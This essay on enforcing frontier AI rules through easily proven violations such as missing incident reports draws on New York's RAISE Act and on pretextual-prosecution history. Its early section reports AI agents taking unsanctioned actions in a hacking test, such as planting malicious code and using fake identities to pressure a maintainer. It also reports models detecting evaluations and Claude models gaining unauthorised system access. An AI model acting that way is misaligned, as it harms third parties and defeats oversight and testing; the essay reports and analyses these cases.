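# Enforcing AI safety through easily proven violations when the dangerous behaviour itself is hard to prove

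## Why dangerous AI behaviour is hard to prove, and what can be punished instead

When authorities cannot prove that someone did serious harm, they sometimes punish a smaller breach that they can prove, such as a false record, a missing licence or an unpaid tax. Lawyers and economists have studied this practice for decades, mostly in ordinary criminal law. Governments now want to stop the most capable AI models from doing gravely dangerous things, such as attacking other people's computer systems or helping someone build a weapon, but this behaviour is hard to prove in court. Because missing paperwork is easy to prove, regulators face the question of whether to base their enforcement on it.

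New York's legislature wrote both kinds of rule into one bill. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose models, which it identified mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. One clause barred a large developer from deploying such a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Another gave the developer 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state. To enforce the ban, the attorney general would have had to convince a court that the model created a risk of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage, and that the risk was unreasonable. Enforcing the reporting rule would have required evidence only that an incident occurred, when the developer learned of it, and that the developer didn't report it in time.

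According to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that removed the ban and kept the 72-hour report. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It allows penalties when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own published safety framework. A missing document is easier to prove than an unreported incident. Most of the incidents that a developer must report have already caused death, injury or catastrophic damage, so the attorney general may have to prove part of the danger to show that the developer should have reported it.

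A rule's core harm is the danger it exists to prevent. A proxy violation is an easily proven breach that authorities punish partly because of a core harm they would struggle to prove.

### What a case about the core harm must show

The claimant in an injury lawsuit usually has to prove what the defendant did (conduct), that a careful person in the same position would have acted differently (fault), that the act led to the injury (causation), and that someone suffered a loss (damage). A regulator enforcing a ban on unreasonable risk doesn't have to prove a loss but must prove the probability of one.

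Conduct can be hard to prove even when computers keep logs, because the same model does not always do the same thing with the same task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one, out of 35. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm. It cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or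 say when the agent understood that its targets were real. A lawyer for the developer could point to the disabled filters and the 112 runs without such action, while a lawyer for the state could answer that Mythos 5 misbehaved in about one attempt out of five.

Testing the model again under controlled conditions may not settle the matter, because models can often distinguish tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from safety tests and some from real users, and asked them to identify which were tests. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites similar evidence from measurements of a model's internal activity, which showed signs of test recognition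 in about 26% of the problems on one standard coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations.

Whether models act on this recognition is much less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, one model behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but the benchmark showed no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. In court, even modest doubt would help whichever side disliked the result. A developer could argue that the artificial setting caused a bad score, and a regulator could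 argue that a model with a good score behaved well only because it suspected a test. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent", because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave, while older tests measure only what it can do.

The developer holds most of the evidence. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons, where inspectors can look for enrichment plants and satellites can photograph them. From the outside, a large training run on rented computers looks the same as running a weather forecast. The company has records, but they are vast and it reads them first. When Anthropic (2026) reviewed incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, its first search missed one of them. The company later regretted an early statement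 about what the models had believed, and it could not find a single root cause. The nonprofit METR is investigating the same incidents from outside, with access Anthropic agreed to give. A court or regulator that relied on the company's first account would have had an incomplete list of incidents and an interpretation that the company later revised.

Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites cases in which manufacturers' internal risk assessments served as evidence of hazards they knew about or could have known about. As a result, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, lawyers commonly warn companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may one day show the document to a jury. Even an email in which an engineer responsibly reports a flaw may become evidence against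 the employer.

Even when both sides agree on the facts, the court needs a standard of care. *Operational Agency* favours asking what a "reasonable AI developer" would have done, considering the strength of the safeguards, the provision for human oversight and the limits set in training. That works best where a profession has established practices to compare with, and AI developers have few. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests that a future standard from NIST, the US standards agency, could come to define accepted practice. It also mentions a disputed formula under which conduct is negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is the size of the loss, and B is what the defendant gained by running the risk (in the classic version, the cost of the precaution it skipped). If the possible loss is $1 billion and the precaution costs $100,000, skipping it is negligent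 when the probability of disaster is one in a thousand (an expected loss of $1 million), but not when it is one in a hundred thousand (an expected loss of $10,000).

Nobody can measure P for the worst harms, because they have not happened. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from future human-level AI is not meaningful without past data. Casper and colleagues reply that a clean record can mislead, citing the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Each side could supply an expert witness, and a judge would have little basis for choosing between them.

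Causation is also hard to prove. Courts usually limit liability to harm that the defendant could have foreseen. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this test is hard to apply to language models, since a developer cannot predict which particular error a model will make in response to a new request. The difficulty depends on how precisely the court describes the harm, because a developer may be unable to foresee a given attack and still foresee attacks in general. If a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards ("jailbreaks" it) and uses the output to hurt people, the developer can also argue that the user's act broke the causal chain, a defence that *The AI Criminal Mastermind* discusses. Under the definition of critical harm in New York's original bill, harm inflicted by another person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other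 person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of them, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amendments dropped those conditions, according to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison of the New York and California laws by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. The amended act still lets a large developer argue that someone else was responsible.

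Courts have faced a version of this problem in tort law, the body of law on compensation for injuries. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how consumers in the mid-twentieth century often could not prove that a manufacturer had been careless, and how courts responded with strict product liability, which reduces or removes the need to prove negligence when a defective product injures someone. A similar rule for AI would remove much of the dispute over fault, but claimants would still have to prove causation and damage, so they could not bring a claim until an injury had occurred.

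### Standards of proof

How sure a court has to be depends on the kind of case. In a criminal trial the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, meaning the evidence leaves no sensible explanation except guilt. In most civil cases the claimant only has to show that the claim is more likely to be true than not, a standard known as the "balance of probabilities", or "preponderance of the evidence" in American usage. The gap is wide enough for two juries to reach opposite results about the same events. In 1995 a criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of two murders, and in 1997 a civil jury held him liable for the deaths.

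A case about core harm is easier to prove under the civil standard, but still not easy. Suppose a regulator has an 80% chance of persuading the court on each of conduct, fault, causation and damage. If the four are independent, its chance of winning on all of them is about 41% (0.8⁴). In a case that depends on one fact, such as whether a document arrived by the deadline, its chance of winning might be 95%. These figures are invented, but a regulator with a small legal staff has to make roughly this calculation before it sues.

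### Three ways to punish something else

A pretextual charge uses an offence that already exists for some other reason. For example, city officials who suspect a bar owner of letting dealers sell drugs on the premises, but cannot prove it, might prosecute the owner over an expired fire certificate. Al Capone's conviction for tax evasion is a famous case. The prosecutor chooses which offence to charge, and the charge does not mention the suspicion behind it.

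Legislators can also write a proxy offence, which forbids conduct that is harmless in itself but tends to accompany a harm. For instance, British law forbids carrying a kitchen knife in the street without a good reason. Police can find a knife in a bag far more easily than they can prove that its owner meant to stab someone. People can also read the rule beforehand, whereas they cannot know a prosecutor's private suspicions. However, the rule will catch some people who intended no harm.

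An information duty obliges people to keep records, report, publish or speak truthfully. A driver who hits a parked car, for example, must leave a name and address, and commits an offence by driving away without doing so, even if the dent is small. New York's 72-hour rule is a duty of this kind. Such a duty is useful apart from punishment, because a report may reach the authorities while they can still do something about the danger. Casper and colleagues base their argument for early AI regulation on that use. They distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules now. They also consider the objection that the information could lead to heavier regulation and lawsuits, and reply that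 people would still have to decide what to do with the evidence, which may not reassure developers.

One case can involve more than one of these strategies. For example, an attorney general who pursues one developer for a late report, after overlooking late reports from others, is using an information duty as a pretext.

### From individual defendants to companies

Most research on proxy violations concerns the criminal punishment of individuals, whereas most AI enforcement is civil and targets companies. Under New York's amended act, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes similar civil enforcement in California, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

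The older findings therefore apply only in part. Much of the unease about pretextual charges comes from what a conviction does to a person, so a fine on a company is less worrying. Deterrence may also be weaker. New York's penalties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine cannot exceed 0.2% of a year's revenue, although bad publicity could cost much more. Compelled reporting is legally simpler with companies because, unlike people, they have no privilege against self-incrimination in the United States. A company whose compliance department deals with the same regulator every year can also learn exactly what a record has to contain, which a one-time defendant cannot.

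### Deterrence, legitimacy and distortion

Three tests make it possible to compare a bootlegger's tax returns with an AI developer's incident reports.

Enforcement deters dangerous behaviour if it reduces the core harm, not just the number of proxy violations. This depends on marginal deterrence, the extra expected penalty for acting unsafely compared with acting safely. Suppose the fine for a late report is $1 million, the state catches every late report, and reckless developers report late 30% of the time and careful ones 10%. Reckless developers then pay $200,000 more per report on average. If both groups are late equally often, the fine doesn't deter recklessness, however large it is.

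Legitimacy concerns how much public trust, or willingness to cooperate, the authorities lose through the way they enforce a rule. For example, an engineer who expects every candid report to be used as evidence in court may stop being candid.

Distortion is a change in behaviour that improves the record without reducing the core harm. For example, a developer that narrows its definition of "incident" will report fewer incidents the following year even though its models are no safer.

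## Al Capone's tax conviction and the case against pretextual charges

In 1931 Al Capone was Chicago's leading gangster. Newspaper readers across the United States knew that he sold illegal alcohol on a huge scale, bribed much of the city's government and had rivals killed. Prosecutors could not easily prove any of this in court, so they charged him with failing to pay income tax. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1927, in the case of the bootlegger Manley Sullivan, that people who earned their money from crime still had to file tax returns, and Capone's brother Ralph had a tax conviction from 1929. According to *Al Capone's Revenge* (Richman and Stuntz, 2005), Capone still called the charge "a lot of bunk" and said that the government could not collect legal taxes on illegal money. The jury found him guilty, and he went to a federal penitentiary.

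The conviction put one dangerous man in prison. It is much harder to tell whether the conviction reduced bootlegging or murder by anyone else, partly because Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol, ended two years later.

### What these cases have in common

Richman and Stuntz, two American law professors, see four features in Capone's case that recur in later ones. Investigators found evidence of a lesser crime while looking into a worse one. The state must punish that lesser crime occasionally but cannot punish it often, because far more people cheat on their taxes than any government could prosecute. The lesser crime was also easier to prove than the worse one. Finally, the defendant was famous, which seems unrelated to the other three features.

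Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman and television presenter, fits the pattern. Federal investigators suspected her of insider trading, but a jury convicted her of obstructing justice and lying to investigators. President Bill Clinton's case is similar. The independent counsel Kenneth Starr first investigated him over suspected fraud in an Arkansas property venture called Whitewater. The House of Representatives impeached Clinton for lying under oath and obstructing justice over his affair with Monica Lewinsky, and the Senate acquitted him.

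### The usual defence

Defendants in such cases complain that the government has singled them out. The government answers that tax evasion and lying to investigators are real crimes, for which it could prosecute anyone, and that committing large crimes should not spare gangsters from punishment for small ones. Courts almost always accept this answer. Richman and Stuntz think the courts are mostly right about fairness to the defendant.

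One reason to bring pretextual charges is efficiency. Investigators who searched at random for perjury or tax fraud would spend most of their time on people against whom they could prove nothing. When they come across a lesser crime during another investigation, they have already done much of the work. Richman and Stuntz call this a "detour", after the Michelin guides, which rate some sights as worth a detour but not a trip. Prosecuting famous defendants also attracts publicity, so a government that can bring only a few tax cases gets more deterrence from each.

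Another reason is that the risk of punishing an innocent person is low. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5% chance that a defendant is innocent of the lesser crime and a 20% chance that they are innocent of the worse one. If the two are independent, the chance that they are innocent of both is only 1%. But there is also a 19% chance that they committed only the lesser crime, which weakens the argument because most people who do so are never prosecuted.

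Richman and Stuntz reply that juries and the public tend to reject the worst cases. A jury acquitted Mike Espy, a former cabinet member whom another independent counsel had prosecuted over gifts that included Super Bowl tickets, and by 1999 about two-thirds of Americans had a negative opinion of Starr. But juries can't protect a defendant who never goes to trial. Someone facing 20 years in prison on the main charge may plead guilty to a trivial one, even if no jury would have thought it worth punishing. Richman and Stuntz accept this but point out that the same pressure exists whenever prosecutors can choose among charges with very different sentences.

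Critics have worried more about the prosecutor's power to choose the target. The legal scholar Monroe Freedman argued in 1967 that a determined prosecutor could find something to charge almost anyone with. Little's *Selective and vindictive prosecution* notes that the 2025 indictments of the former FBI director James Comey and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, raised concerns that the government was prosecuting people for improper reasons.

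Dorf on Law's *When Pretexts Make Sense* (2009) accepts that pretexts are sometimes necessary, but objects to them when the conduct the government is really after, such as steroid use, may not deserve prosecution at all. Richman and Stuntz draw the line at trivial charges, as in one Illinois case. Police in Champaign had orders to arrest suspected prostitutes for any offence they could find, and they arrested one woman for riding a bicycle without a bell. They searched her and found drugs, but the appeal court threw out her drug conviction. Richman and Stuntz found very few similar decisions.

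Richman and Stuntz also found few long academic treatments of the subject. They cite Harry Litman's article *Pretextual Prosecution* (2004) as a recent exception that covers the standard debate more fully than their own brief review. In an earlier article, Litman and Jamie Gorelick, who both worked in the Justice Department at the time, had defended broad criminal laws. They argued that Congress may forbid conduct even if it wants prosecutors to charge only a small percentage of cases, because prosecutors' own discretion is the best check on their use of such laws. Richman and Stuntz trust that discretion less, for reasons that have little to do with the defendant.

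### Charges as signals

Richman and Stuntz argue that the public has a larger interest in an honest charge than the accused, whose interest is the only one the usual debate considers. When prosecutors convict a murderer of murder, voters and the legislators who oversee the police and prosecutors learn that the police solved the killing and gathered good evidence, and perhaps how the killer's organisation worked. If the murderer pleads guilty to tax evasion instead, they learn only that someone evaded taxes, and they cannot tell whether the prosecutors solved a murder or gave up on one.

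Starr's investigation caused this kind of confusion. The public had wanted to know whether Clinton had committed fraud, and the Lewinsky affair did not help answer that. Voters also could not judge Starr's work, because they could not tell whether he had turned to the affair because Clinton was guilty of a serious fraud that Starr could not prove, or because a sex scandal would bring headlines. Starr's successor eventually reported that the evidence on the original suspicions was insufficient for a conviction.

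Criminal charges also send a signal to would-be criminals. Someone thinking of opening an illegal brewery ought to expect prison for running it. In Richman and Stuntz's reading, other gangsters could draw a different lesson from Capone's fate: stay out of the newspapers and "at least pretend to pay your taxes". Anthony Accardo, who took over much of Capone's organisation, never spent a night in jail and died in 1992 at the age of 86, while prosecutors brought down better-known mobsters such as Lucky Luciano and Frank Costello. A few careers can't prove that criminals learned the lesson, but the incentive is clear enough. A gangster can avoid the tax charge by paying tax on his bootlegging income, and carry on bootlegging. Once he does, the tax law gives him no reason to commit fewer murders.

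The strategy also weakened tax law. After Capone, federal prosecutors regularly used tax charges against mobsters, drug dealers and corrupt officials. Ordinary tax cheats knew they received little attention, so the threat of prosecution did much less to make people pay. In 1999 an official review criticised the criminal investigators of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, for concentrating on illegal income and neglecting their main job. A state could weaken AI reporting rules in the same way if it fined only developers it suspected of something worse, because the others would learn that they could safely report late.

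Prosecutors have little reason to stop bringing pretextual charges, because they get the credit for a conviction, while the loss of public trust comes later and mostly affects other people.

The signals matter less when the public has another source of information. In the early 1960s Robert Kennedy's Justice Department prosecuted a former Capone gunman under a law protecting migratory birds, after agents found 563 game birds in his freezer, 539 over the limit. Richman and Stuntz think such cases may have done society no harm. Reporters wrote about the leading Mafia families and the police counted murders, so people knew without a trial that organised crime existed. If they are right, pretextual charges do the most damage where the public has no independent way to learn about the core harm. This is largely true of AI, since developers hold most of the evidence of what their models have done.

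Cuéllar, in *The Institutional Logic of Preventive Crime*, takes a more favourable view of using criminal law against risks rather than completed harms. Criminal investigators become good at finding hidden information, and they tend to be more independent than ordinary regulators, who face heavy pressure from the industries they regulate. Politicians can also use criminal enforcement to show a sceptical public that the state is competent. When Congress made money laundering a crime, for example, supporters of new financial reporting rules could present them as crime prevention. This argument supports proxy offences better than pretextual charges, because pretextual charges hide the reason for the prosecution from voters.

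### Terrorism cases after 2001

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Attorney General John Ashcroft promised to treat suspected terrorists as Kennedy had treated mobsters. Prosecutors charged them with whatever they could prove, such as immigration offences, document fraud or false statements. They had good reasons. Members of a terrorist cell may break few laws before they attack, so a government that waits for proof of the plot may act too late. A minor charge can get a suspect off the street and put pressure on him to cooperate. It also lets prosecutors avoid a terrorism trial, in which they might have to reveal secret sources.

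The Justice Department ran into difficulty when Congress and journalists asked for results. In January 2003 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined 288 convictions from the 2002 fiscal year that the department had counted as related to terrorism. It found that at least 132 (46%) were misclassified and called the accuracy of the other 156 questionable. Two months later Ashcroft told a House committee about 212 criminal charges and 108 convictions or guilty pleas related to terrorism. When a member asked whether the charges themselves concerned terrorism, Ashcroft said that the defendants were people "we believe are related to terrorism" and that some of the charges were for offences such as document fraud.

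In December 2003 TRAC, a research group at Syracuse University that collects federal enforcement data, published its own count. Of the people investigators had referred to prosecutors in terrorism or anti-terrorism cases since the end of September 2001, courts had convicted 879 and sent 373 to prison, mostly for short terms. Mark Corallo, the Justice Department's spokesman, replied that TRAC had ignored the value of disrupting plots early, and reminded reporters that the government had prosecuted Capone for tax evasion. Both sides could be right, because a short sentence for visa fraud is consistent with either a harmless person who lied on a form or a dangerous one whom prosecutors caught in time. The department may have stopped real attacks, but it had no court findings to show that it had.

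Richman and Stuntz add that a series of minor charges against Arab Americans and people from the Middle East, with no proven link to terrorism, would encourage accusations of ethnic profiling. (The Justice Department later faced similar accusations when it prosecuted scientists over undisclosed research ties to China.)

Even so, they don't want prosecutors to abandon the method in terrorism cases, where "there may be no realistic alternative". They call it a convenience against the Mafia and probably a necessity against terrorists. They advise using it less everywhere else, so that the public is more willing to trust the government when it has to ask. They even say the Justice Department would have been better off letting Capone go. This is hard to accept, because the department's trouble with its terrorism statistics came 70 years later and had plenty of more recent causes, while Capone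 was violent and free to order more killings.

### Why federal prosecutors use the method more

Most American prosecutors work for counties, and their chiefs usually have to win elections. Richman and Stuntz argue that these local prosecutors rarely use pretextual charges for serious crimes, because voters hold them responsible for a short list of offences too serious to ignore. The FBI publishes counts of murders, robberies and similar crimes. If a county has three times as many murders as murder prosecutions, a rival candidate can say so, even if the prosecutor has imprisoned many of the killers for something else. Local prosecutors also have little time to look for substitute charges. Their number grew from 17,000 in 1974 to 20,000 in 1990, while felony prosecutions more than doubled. And state laws define murder and robbery much as ordinary people do, which makes it hard to stretch those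 laws to cover other conduct.

Federal prosecutors work under almost the opposite conditions. Federal criminal law covers an enormous range of conduct, but local police handle most crime, so nobody expects federal agents to pursue every offence. In 2002 the FBI had 11,248 agents, compared with more than 700,000 state and local officers. No one can count frauds or bribes as the police count bodies. As a result, federal prosecutors can choose a person first and look for a charge afterwards. The laws make this easy. When Richman and Stuntz wrote in 2005, for example, prosecutors could convict local officials of mail fraud for taking secret payments, without proving what the officials gave in return. (In 2010 the Supreme Court limited this kind of fraud to bribes and kickbacks.)

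Investigators can even prompt the lesser crime. Two federal agents visited James Brogan, a union officer, at home unannounced. They already had records showing that he had taken cash from a company that employed members of his union. They asked whether he had received any money from the company, and he said "No". They then told him that they had the records and that lying to federal agents was a crime. His answer had apparently not misled the agents, but in 1998 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction for the false statement by seven votes to two.

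Richman and Stuntz use guilty pleas to test whether local prosecutors replace difficult murder charges with easier ones. If prosecutors did this regularly, almost every defendant would plead guilty. Guilty pleas accounted for about 95% of all state felony convictions in 2000, but only 58% of those for murder and non-negligent manslaughter. Richman and Stuntz conclude that local prosecutors would rather charge murder and sometimes lose. That may be true, but long murder sentences also give defendants less to gain from pleading guilty, which would produce the same pattern.

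Local police do use small offences against serious criminals, but as a way to convict them of the serious crimes. When New York's police began arresting people who jumped the subway turnstiles, about one in seven turned out to be wanted on a warrant for something else, and serious crime on the subway fell sharply. Richman and Stuntz call this "Capone in reverse", because the minor arrest led to a conviction for the major crime. An AI regulator could do the same by treating a missing report as grounds to inspect the developer's models, and then basing any serious case on what the inspection found.

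In most other respects, AI regulators resemble federal prosecutors. They can choose among many possible breaches, and the public has no count of dangerous incidents to judge them by. Mandatory incident reports could eventually provide that count, if developers report honestly.

### Pretextual traffic stops

Celebrity trials are too few for statistics, but police make many pretextual traffic stops. An officer who suspects without evidence that a driver is carrying drugs can wait for the driver to forget a turn signal. *Limits on Traffic Stops* (Bell and Rushin, 2025) explains that American officers may stop a motorist for any technical violation, even if their real purpose is to follow a hunch. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), police in Washington, D.C. had stopped two young Black men for minor traffic violations and seen crack cocaine in the car. The Supreme Court held unanimously that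 the officers' motives did not matter.

Drivers may see it differently. *Are Constitutional Rights Enough?* (Asirvatham and Frakes, 2022) describes the death of Philando Castile, a Black school cafeteria worker whom police around Minneapolis had stopped at least 52 times. In July 2016 an officer radioed a colleague that Castile looked like a robbery suspect, pulled him over, and told him that his brake lights were out. Minutes later the officer shot him dead. A writer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that police should curtail pretextual stops even though they are lawful, because a constitutional tactic can still be unwise.

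Washington State's supreme court banned pretextual stops in 1999 and relaxed the ban in 2012, when it allowed stops for which the officer had mixed motives. To measure the effect of relaxing the ban, Rushin and Edwards (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Pretextual Stops and Racial Profiling*, studied 8,257,527 stops that the Washington State Patrol made from 2008 through 2015. They used difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in stops of white drivers after the 2012 ruling from the change in stops of nonwhite drivers, so that anything that affected both groups equally, such as a larger patrol budget, should cancel out. Stops of nonwhite drivers rose by a statistically significant amount relative to stops of white drivers. They report a similar increase in searches. Most of the extra stops took place in daylight, when officers can more easily see a driver's race, which supports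 the explanation that officers were using the relaxed rule to profile drivers.

Asirvatham and Frakes examined the same legal change, using more than seven million stops, and found little or no effect on racial disparities. One of their objections to Rushin and Edwards's study is that Washington legalised recreational marijuana in the same month as the ruling, which could have changed whom troopers stopped. They added nearly 2.5 million stops from Colorado to separate the two events, because Colorado legalised marijuana within days of Washington but kept its rule on pretexts. The records also lack the driver's race for 27% of the Washington stops, more than the share with a nonwhite driver recorded. Asirvatham and Frakes doubt one of Rushin and Edwards's main approaches, which counted all those drivers as nonwhite. They find the study's alternative approach, which left these stops out, less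 problematic.

The disagreement may be best explained by an objection to how the earlier study measured change. According to Asirvatham and Frakes, that study compared changes in the number of stops, while they compared proportional changes. Suppose troopers in one county cut their stops of white drivers from 1,000 to 900 and their stops of nonwhite drivers from 200 to 180. Both fell by 10%, so the racial balance is unchanged. But white drivers had 100 fewer stops and nonwhite drivers only 20 fewer, so a comparison of raw numbers shows a relative increase of 80 stops for nonwhite drivers. The proportional comparison is more convincing because the two groups differ so much in size. It also showed that disparities were already growing before 2012 and that the ruling did not speed this up.

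The later study shows that changing the constitutional rule made little difference to the state patrol, not that pretextual stops are harmless. One possible reason is that the ban had never restrained troopers much. The penalty for an illegal stop was that a court might exclude the evidence, which matters only if the officer finds something and the defendant can prove the pretext. State troopers also spend most of their time on traffic, so a ban on pretexts might affect city police more. Asirvatham and Frakes found no such effect in Seattle, where they compared districts because the city's data did not record race.

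Neither study measured whether drivers trusted the police less, so the evidence on legitimacy is indirect. Large disparities clearly remain. Goldstein-Street reported that in 2024 the patrol stopped Black drivers at a rate of 154.6 per 1,000, nearly double the rate for white drivers. That figure alone cannot prove bias, since groups may differ in how much and where they drive. The patrol commissioned Washington State University to study stops from 2015 through 2019, and the study found no evidence of systemic bias in the decision to stop. However, one of its five comparisons showed a disproportion that, according to the Washington State Patrol (2022), needed further investigation.

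Results from police forces that changed their own policies are more encouraging for critics of pretexts. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, officers searched Black drivers half as often under a policy limiting pretextual stops as in the previous four years, according to the Policing Project, a research and advocacy group. The Vera Institute's *STOPS Frequently Asked Questions* says that when Fayetteville's police gave up stops unrelated to road safety, crashes fell and other crime did not change. Vera campaigns for fewer such stops and may have picked favourable examples, and a before-and-after comparison in one city can't rule out other causes. But its example from Newington, Connecticut, bears directly on whether easy violations help police catch the people they are after. A police unit there had used minor lighting faults as a reason to stop drivers who might be drunk. After it stopped relying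 on those faults, its drunk-driving arrests rose by 250% and racial disparities fell.

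## Burglars' tools and the economics of punishing a stand-in

A proxy offence avoids the surprise of a pretextual traffic stop, because legislators specify in advance which harmless acts may lead to an arrest. Laws against possessing burglars' tools are the standard example. Carrying a crowbar hurts nobody, but it may suggest a planned burglary.

England passed a law against possessing burglars' tools in 1851, and it influenced many early American ones. These laws vary widely, as Bystranowski and Mungan describe in *Proxy Crimes* (2021). Some list the forbidden tools, while others cover anything "commonly used" for burglary. Some require proof that the owner planned a burglary, others only that the owner knew about the tools. California's list includes screwdrivers, but Florida's supreme court refused in 1973 to allow a conviction merely for having one.

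*Criminal Law: Proof of Intent under Burglary Tool Statutes*, a comment in the *Washington University Law Quarterly*, reports that by the 1950s all but four American states had a law on burglars' tools. Most of the laws required proof of intent. Those of Arkansas and Missouri differed by a single word, yet Missouri's courts required proof of intent and Arkansas's did not. The comment argues that such differences matter little in practice. Almost every tool a burglar uses also has honest uses, so a prosecutor in any state needs more evidence, such as an odd combination of tools or suspicious circumstances. If that is right, prosecutors using these laws don't have to prove a particular burglary, but they still have to prove something suspicious.

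### Bentham's presumed offences

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) noticed that English law contained many offences of this type, which he called "presumed" or "evidentiary" offences. One law forbade removing the identifying marks from shipwrecked goods, because people who did this had usually stolen them. Another forbade a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child, because concealment suggested that she had killed the baby or meant to. A third forbade groups of men to meet armed and in disguise, because this suggested that they planned to fight customs officers.

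Bentham thought the legislature made the suspicious act a crime in itself because it feared that juries "too prone to lenity" would not accept the act as proof of the original crime (quoted in Bystranowski, 2017, *Retributivism, Consequentialism, and the Risk of Punishing the Innocent*). In a country that trusted its courts, he argued, the act could be treated as evidence, and the judges could decide what it proved. The court could then acquit the mother if it believed her explanation, whereas under a strict presumed offence her explanation would make no difference.

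### Benton's bag of tools

In the early 1950s an informer told police in Washington, D.C., that Allen Benton kept burglars' tools in his car. The officers found a bag in the trunk containing a sledgehammer, an axe, two wrecking bars, a hacksaw, a knotted rope and a hand drill. When they asked why he had them, he answered, "What do you think". When they asked what he used them for, he said, "You know what they are used for". The government dropped its charges of housebreaking and larceny before the trial, but a jury convicted him of possessing tools that "reasonably may be employed in the commission of any crime" without being able to account for them "satisfactorily".

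In *Benton v. United States* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeal court for the District of Columbia, overturned the conviction. It read the law as requiring criminal intent but presuming that intent from possession of the tools, leaving the defendant to disprove it. The Supreme Court had held in 1943 that a legislature may presume one fact from another only if there is a "rational connection" between them in common experience. The D.C. Circuit thought that possession of opium or lottery tickets would pass this test, because people generally held them for illegal purposes, but that possession of a sledgehammer would not, because most people who own one use it honestly.

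One judge dissented, saying that the evidence clearly showed Benton's guilt. He was probably right about Benton, whose answers came close to a confession. But the majority had to consider everyone the law covered, including every carpenter in Washington. The majority left open whether the same law could apply to tools that are sinister in themselves.

### What counts as a proxy offence

Bystranowski and Mungan call proxy offences "proxy crimes", and they count harmless conduct as one only if society's only reason to discourage it is to reduce some other harm. This excludes drunk driving, which is dangerous on average even if some drunk drivers get home safely. Other scholars use the term more broadly, for any rule that covers some harmless cases, such as a speed limit. Under the narrower definition, a rule requiring AI developers to report incidents is only partly a proxy, because regulators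 also want the reports for their own sake.

Some proxy offences forbid a step that makes a crime easier, such as possessing burglars' tools. Another example is possessing more than 28 grams of cocaine, which Florida treats as trafficking even without evidence of a sale. Britain and Australia have made it a crime to travel to terrorist-controlled areas without a legitimate purpose, because prosecutors could hardly collect evidence of what travellers did there.

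Other proxy offences cover what people tend to do after a crime to enjoy the proceeds or avoid being caught. American law requires travellers to declare more than $10,000 in cash at the border, mainly because drug dealers and money launderers move large sums. Bystranowski and Mungan include environmental record-keeping offences here, since a company that has dumped waste illegally is more likely than an innocent one to keep bad records.

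Legislators can also take an existing crime and remove the part that is hard to prove. For example, if the law bans officials from accepting gifts, prosecutors don't have to prove that an official took a gift in return for a favour, as they do for bribery.

These differences affect how offenders respond. A burglar can leave his crowbar at home and still break a window. A corrupt official cannot take a bribe without accepting something. A polluter whose honest records would reveal the dumping must falsify them or stop dumping. A record-keeping rule for AI developers deters dangerous behaviour in the same way only if honest records would reveal that behaviour. Otherwise, a reckless developer can comply by filing complete and truthful records without becoming any more careful.

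### When a proxy offence is worth having

Bystranowski and Mungan compare the benefits of a proxy offence with its drawbacks. The offence can make the main crime less profitable, as when a money launderer has to find a more expensive way to move cash. It can also let the police intervene before the main crime happens, and make punishment more likely because the prosecutor has less to prove. But some honest people will give up harmless activities, and the state must pay for policing, trials and prisons. The people convicted also suffer, whether or not they committed the main crime.

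In simplified notation, the offence is worth having if:

g × [H₀ − (1 − q) × H₁] > (1 − g) × B + C

Here g is the share of the population who are potential offenders. H₀ is the average harm each would do if the offence did not exist, and H₁ is the average harm each would attempt if it did. q is the chance that the offence lets the police stop that attempted harm in time. B is the average value a law-abiding person loses by giving up the harmless conduct, and C is the cost of enforcement and punishment per resident.

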